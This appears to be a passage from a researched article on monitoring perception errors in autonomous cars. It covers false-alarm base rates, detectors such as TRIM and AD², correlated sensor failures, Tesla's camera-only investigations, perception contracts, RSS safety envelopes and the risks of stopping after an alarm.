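Two models are less useful as a check if they fail together. The alterations that ruined one detector also cut the accuracy score of a segmentation model with the same backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) from 19.8 to 1.5, and that of a segmentation model with a different backbone from 21.0 to 9.4. Similar models still tended to disagree, because they made different errors, so comparing their outputs raised an alarm. But the car would then have no correct output to use. Pairs with different designs were less likely to fail together, but they also disagreed slightly more on clean images, which makes false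 alarms more likely.

Monitors can reject some perception errors because the output is physically impossible. In the tests on recorded video, one perturbation shifted openpilot's estimate of the distance to a nearby car by an average of 34 metres. If an error of that size appeared between two frames at 20 frames a second, it would imply that the car had moved at almost 700 metres per second, and a simple limit on the speed of tracked objects would reject it. The same limit would accept an estimate that drifted slowly as fog thickened. Other plausibility rules would accept a speed limit sign misread as 50 on a street where 50 is a normal limit, and would reject some things that are rare but real, such as a car facing backwards on a tow truck.

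### A thousand false alarms for each error

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of wrong frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones, and one frame in 100,000 is wrong. Ten million frames include 100 wrong ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms:

(9,999,900 × 0.01) / (100 × 0.95) ≈ 1,050 false alarms for each true one

At 20 frames a second, there would be a false alarm every five seconds. A car that braked each time would be unusable, and a driver who heard a chime each time would soon ignore it.

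Real monitors therefore combine evidence over time. Suppose this one alerts the rest of the car only if at least three frames in a group of five look suspicious. If false alarms occurred at random, about one group in 100,000 would cause a false alert, which is about one every seven hours. An error that lasted all five frames would still cause an alert 99.9% of the time. Waiting for five frames takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres.

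False alarms are seldom random, though. A shadow that looks suspicious in one frame usually looks suspicious in the next, so checking several frames helps less than it would if false alarms were random. Yatbaz and colleagues measured the benefit with TRIM, which examines a lidar detector's internal values for signs that it has missed a road user ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The detector had missed at least one road user in 15% of the frames. When set to catch 95% of these failures, a monitor that looked at single frames raised false alarms on 81.8% of the frames where the detector had missed none. With four frames covering 1.5 seconds, the rate fell to 75.9%.

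Even then, a frame with an alarm had only an 18% chance of containing a miss, compared with 15% for a frame chosen at random. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

Monitors for deliberate changes have far better results. The table compares TRIM with AD², Sahu and colleagues' attack detector for end-to-end driving systems, and with the detector for vision-language models in *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026).

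| Monitor | What it had to detect | Share caught | False alarms on normal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Road users missed in real lidar recordings | 95% | 75.9% |
| AD² | Blur, coloured strips and false objects in simulated camera images | 100% | 0 of 1,780 |
| VoteAlign | One known type of attack on images | 99.97% | 27 of 100,000 |

AD² takes only 0.16 milliseconds to compare overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. Its perfect score is less conclusive than it looks. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 1,780 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. The test used the same three kinds of disturbance as the training images, and the researchers assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector. The classifier's only labels are "clean" and those three disturbances, so it has no label for other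 conditions such as low sun.

VoteAlign's false-alarm rate was measured on many more images, although they were not driving scenes. If one frame in 100,000 were wrong, a car with that rate would still get 27 false alarms for each true one.

TRIM probably did worse because its task was harder. An artificial disturbance can leave a trace throughout an image, but there may be no such trace when a perception system misses a cyclist in an ordinary scene. TRIM's result therefore better indicates how well a monitor would catch everyday errors.

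### Cameras, radar and lidar

A second sensor can correct an error as well as flag it. Radar can measure the distance to a van that glare has hidden from the camera, and lidar can detect an obstacle in the dark. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million.

Two sensors' misses may not be independent. Suppose heavy snow accounts for 1% of driving, and each sensor misses 9% of obstacles in snow and 0.01% otherwise, independently of the other sensor within each condition. Each misses about one obstacle in 1,000 overall. If their misses were independent across all driving, both would miss the same obstacle about one time in a million. Because snow impairs both sensors, they both miss it about one time in 12,000, roughly 80 times as often.

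Shared training data can have the same effect. If engineers train the camera and lidar networks on the same drives, and those drives include nobody lying in the road, both networks may miss such a person even though both sensors recorded them.

Fusion software, which combines data from the sensors, can also make them less independent. Transfuser uses both lidar and cameras, yet it failed almost completely when Sahu and colleagues blurred only the camera images. The intact lidar data did not protect the car because one network combined the two sources. A separate braking system that used only lidar would avoid this weakness.

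Engineers would then have to decide what the car does when the two systems disagree. If it brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it will miss fewer obstacles but brake for false detections from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it will brake for fewer false detections but fail to brake for any obstacle that either system misses.

### The dispute over camera-only cars

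Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021. Supporters of camera-only designs argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap and that using one kind of sensor avoids conflicts between different kinds. Critics reply that glare, fog or dust can degrade all the cameras at once.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) offers some evidence on false alarms. It closes an investigation, covering 695,000 Teslas, into cars that slowed for no apparent reason, typically by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many complaints described this happening on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the road surface. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes, and found that part of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the company's move to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and only 19 incidents were reported in 2025.

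The decline suggests that software can reduce false braking without radar, although complaints also rose and fell with publicity. The decline doesn't show whether the cars began to miss more real obstacles. If engineers simply require stronger evidence before the car brakes, it will brake falsely less often but miss more obstacles.

NHTSA's separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility concerns missed obstacles. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, it did not know which cars had the technique. In July, it asked Tesla for its tests and all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is only weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

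Elon Musk may be less opposed to radar than Tesla's design suggests. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by the news site Electrek, he privately acknowledged that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

A fair test of radar would compare the same car and software with and without it, in the same glare and dust. Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's can't show whether radar helps, because the two companies' cars differ in much more than their sensors.

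A car that relies on cameras needs to detect when they can't see, and even a blocked lens can be hard to detect. An investigation of Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a parked car with nobody at the wheel, found that the system failed to detect a blockage and hit parked vehicles. Tesla improved the check on 15 January 2025, then updated it twice more that month because it was missing snow and condensation, Electrek reported.

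### How wrong can perception be?

Engineers can design the car to tolerate errors up to a stated size rather than try to detect every one. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) points out that studies of driving control usually assume ideal perception instead.

A perception contract states the size. For each true situation x, such as a gap of 30 metres to the car ahead, the contract M(x) lists the readings that perception may give. It has to meet two conditions:

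- Conformance: in all the stated weather and light, the actual reading is always in M(x).
- Correctness: whichever reading in M(x) the controller receives, the car stays safe.

The contract might allow errors of up to 10%, so a true gap of 30 metres could produce any reading from 27 to 33 metres. On the road, the car has only the reading and must estimate the true gap from it. A reading of 30 metres could come from any true gap between 27.3 and 33.3 metres, so the cautious choice is to drive as if the gap were 27.3 metres.

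*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested this idea in the CARLA simulator. The car had to keep its lane and follow another vehicle in 54 scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods. With perfect perception, it drove safely in all 54. With ordinary camera networks, it drove safely only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

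The team then used about 5,000 recorded examples to train a Bayesian network that turned each reading into a set of possible true situations, and the controller acted on the riskiest one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the improvement did not come merely from driving very slowly.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true situation lay outside the predicted set. On separate test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time, but the mathematical guarantee requires 100%. Safety also depended on the steering method. In the five kinds of bad weather, one method was safe in all 15 scenarios after correction, while another was safe in only six.

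*VISION-SLS* (2026) describes a controller with a hard safety guarantee that holds only if perception error stays within an assumed bound. Engineers estimate such a bound from recorded data, so glare or a sticker missing from that data could cause a larger error. The car can't directly check whether the bound still holds, because it would need to know the true situation.

### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is a set of limits within which a car can still avoid a collision. A simple program checks each planned movement against the limits and overrides the planner if necessary. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the company Mobileye published in 2017. It includes a formula for the minimum gap to the vehicle ahead:

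d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is about 23 metres.

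RSS is attractive because engineers can check a short formula much more thoroughly than a neural network. But the formula uses the distances and speeds that perception supplies. If the car ahead is 15 metres away and perception reports 49, as could happen with the openpilot error, the check treats the gap as safe and does not intervene. RSS also requires caution where visibility is limited, which helps only if the car detects the limited visibility.

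The cars in the perception-contract study already used the RSS formula for emergency braking, but this did not prevent the 45 failures with the camera networks. Some of those failures were lane departures, which that formula, which sets following distance, does not address, so the result does not measure RSS alone.

A safety envelope can still reduce the harm from errors in other parts of perception. A car that wrongly accepts a speed limit of 50 should brake for a pedestrian it has detected correctly, though it will need more room to stop.

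### When to slow, stop or call a person

The right response to an alarm depends on how much harm that response would do if the alarm were false. In the base-rate example, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the benefit of dealing with one real error outweighs the harm of 1,050 needless interventions. That may be true if the car only eases off the accelerator for a second, but it is very unlikely to be true if it makes an emergency stop on a motorway.

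*RESCUE* (2026) calculates this break-even point for robots controlled by AI models. In one test, a monitor caught 87.9% of failures, but acting on its alarms would have done more good than harm only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1%. The target rate was 5%, and the actual rate was 7.25%.

A car can match its response to the strength of the evidence. For the sunlit sign, the least disruptive response is to stay at 30 until a map or another sign confirms the higher limit. In fog, slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitor more time to collect evidence. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam et al., 2026) describes monitors that can switch the car to a reduced mode or start a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Calling a remote worker suits problems that can wait while the car is stopped.

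Acting on an alarm can prevent crashes. In simulations for *Dual Stress* (2026), braking fully from the moment of the alarm avoided 82 of 85 collisions. The researchers had not yet tried braking at times without an alarm, so it is unclear how much the alarm's timing mattered.

The backup controller is sometimes weaker than the monitor that triggers it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated failures and found late or missing detection in only nine. More often, the backup controller could not recover, for instance in dense traffic.

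Stopping can also be dangerous. The drivers in the Tesla braking investigation typically pressed the accelerator to override the car, which may help explain why nobody crashed. A driverless car has nobody to do that, and it may stay where it stopped. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a Motor1 article, describes two robotaxis that stood at a traffic light for 50 minutes until a woman behind them called the police. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reported that cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Flat batteries are not a perception problem, but a car that stops after an alarm can block a street in the same way. Federal regulators have also criticised driverless cars for obstructing fire engines and ambulances, according to Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving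 Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*.

Pulling over is safer only if the car has perceived its surroundings correctly. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over and dragged her about 6 metres.

The condition that triggers an alarm can also make it more dangerous for the car to stop. If low sun has blinded the cameras and the car stops in its lane, drivers coming up behind may be looking into the same sun and not see the car in time.
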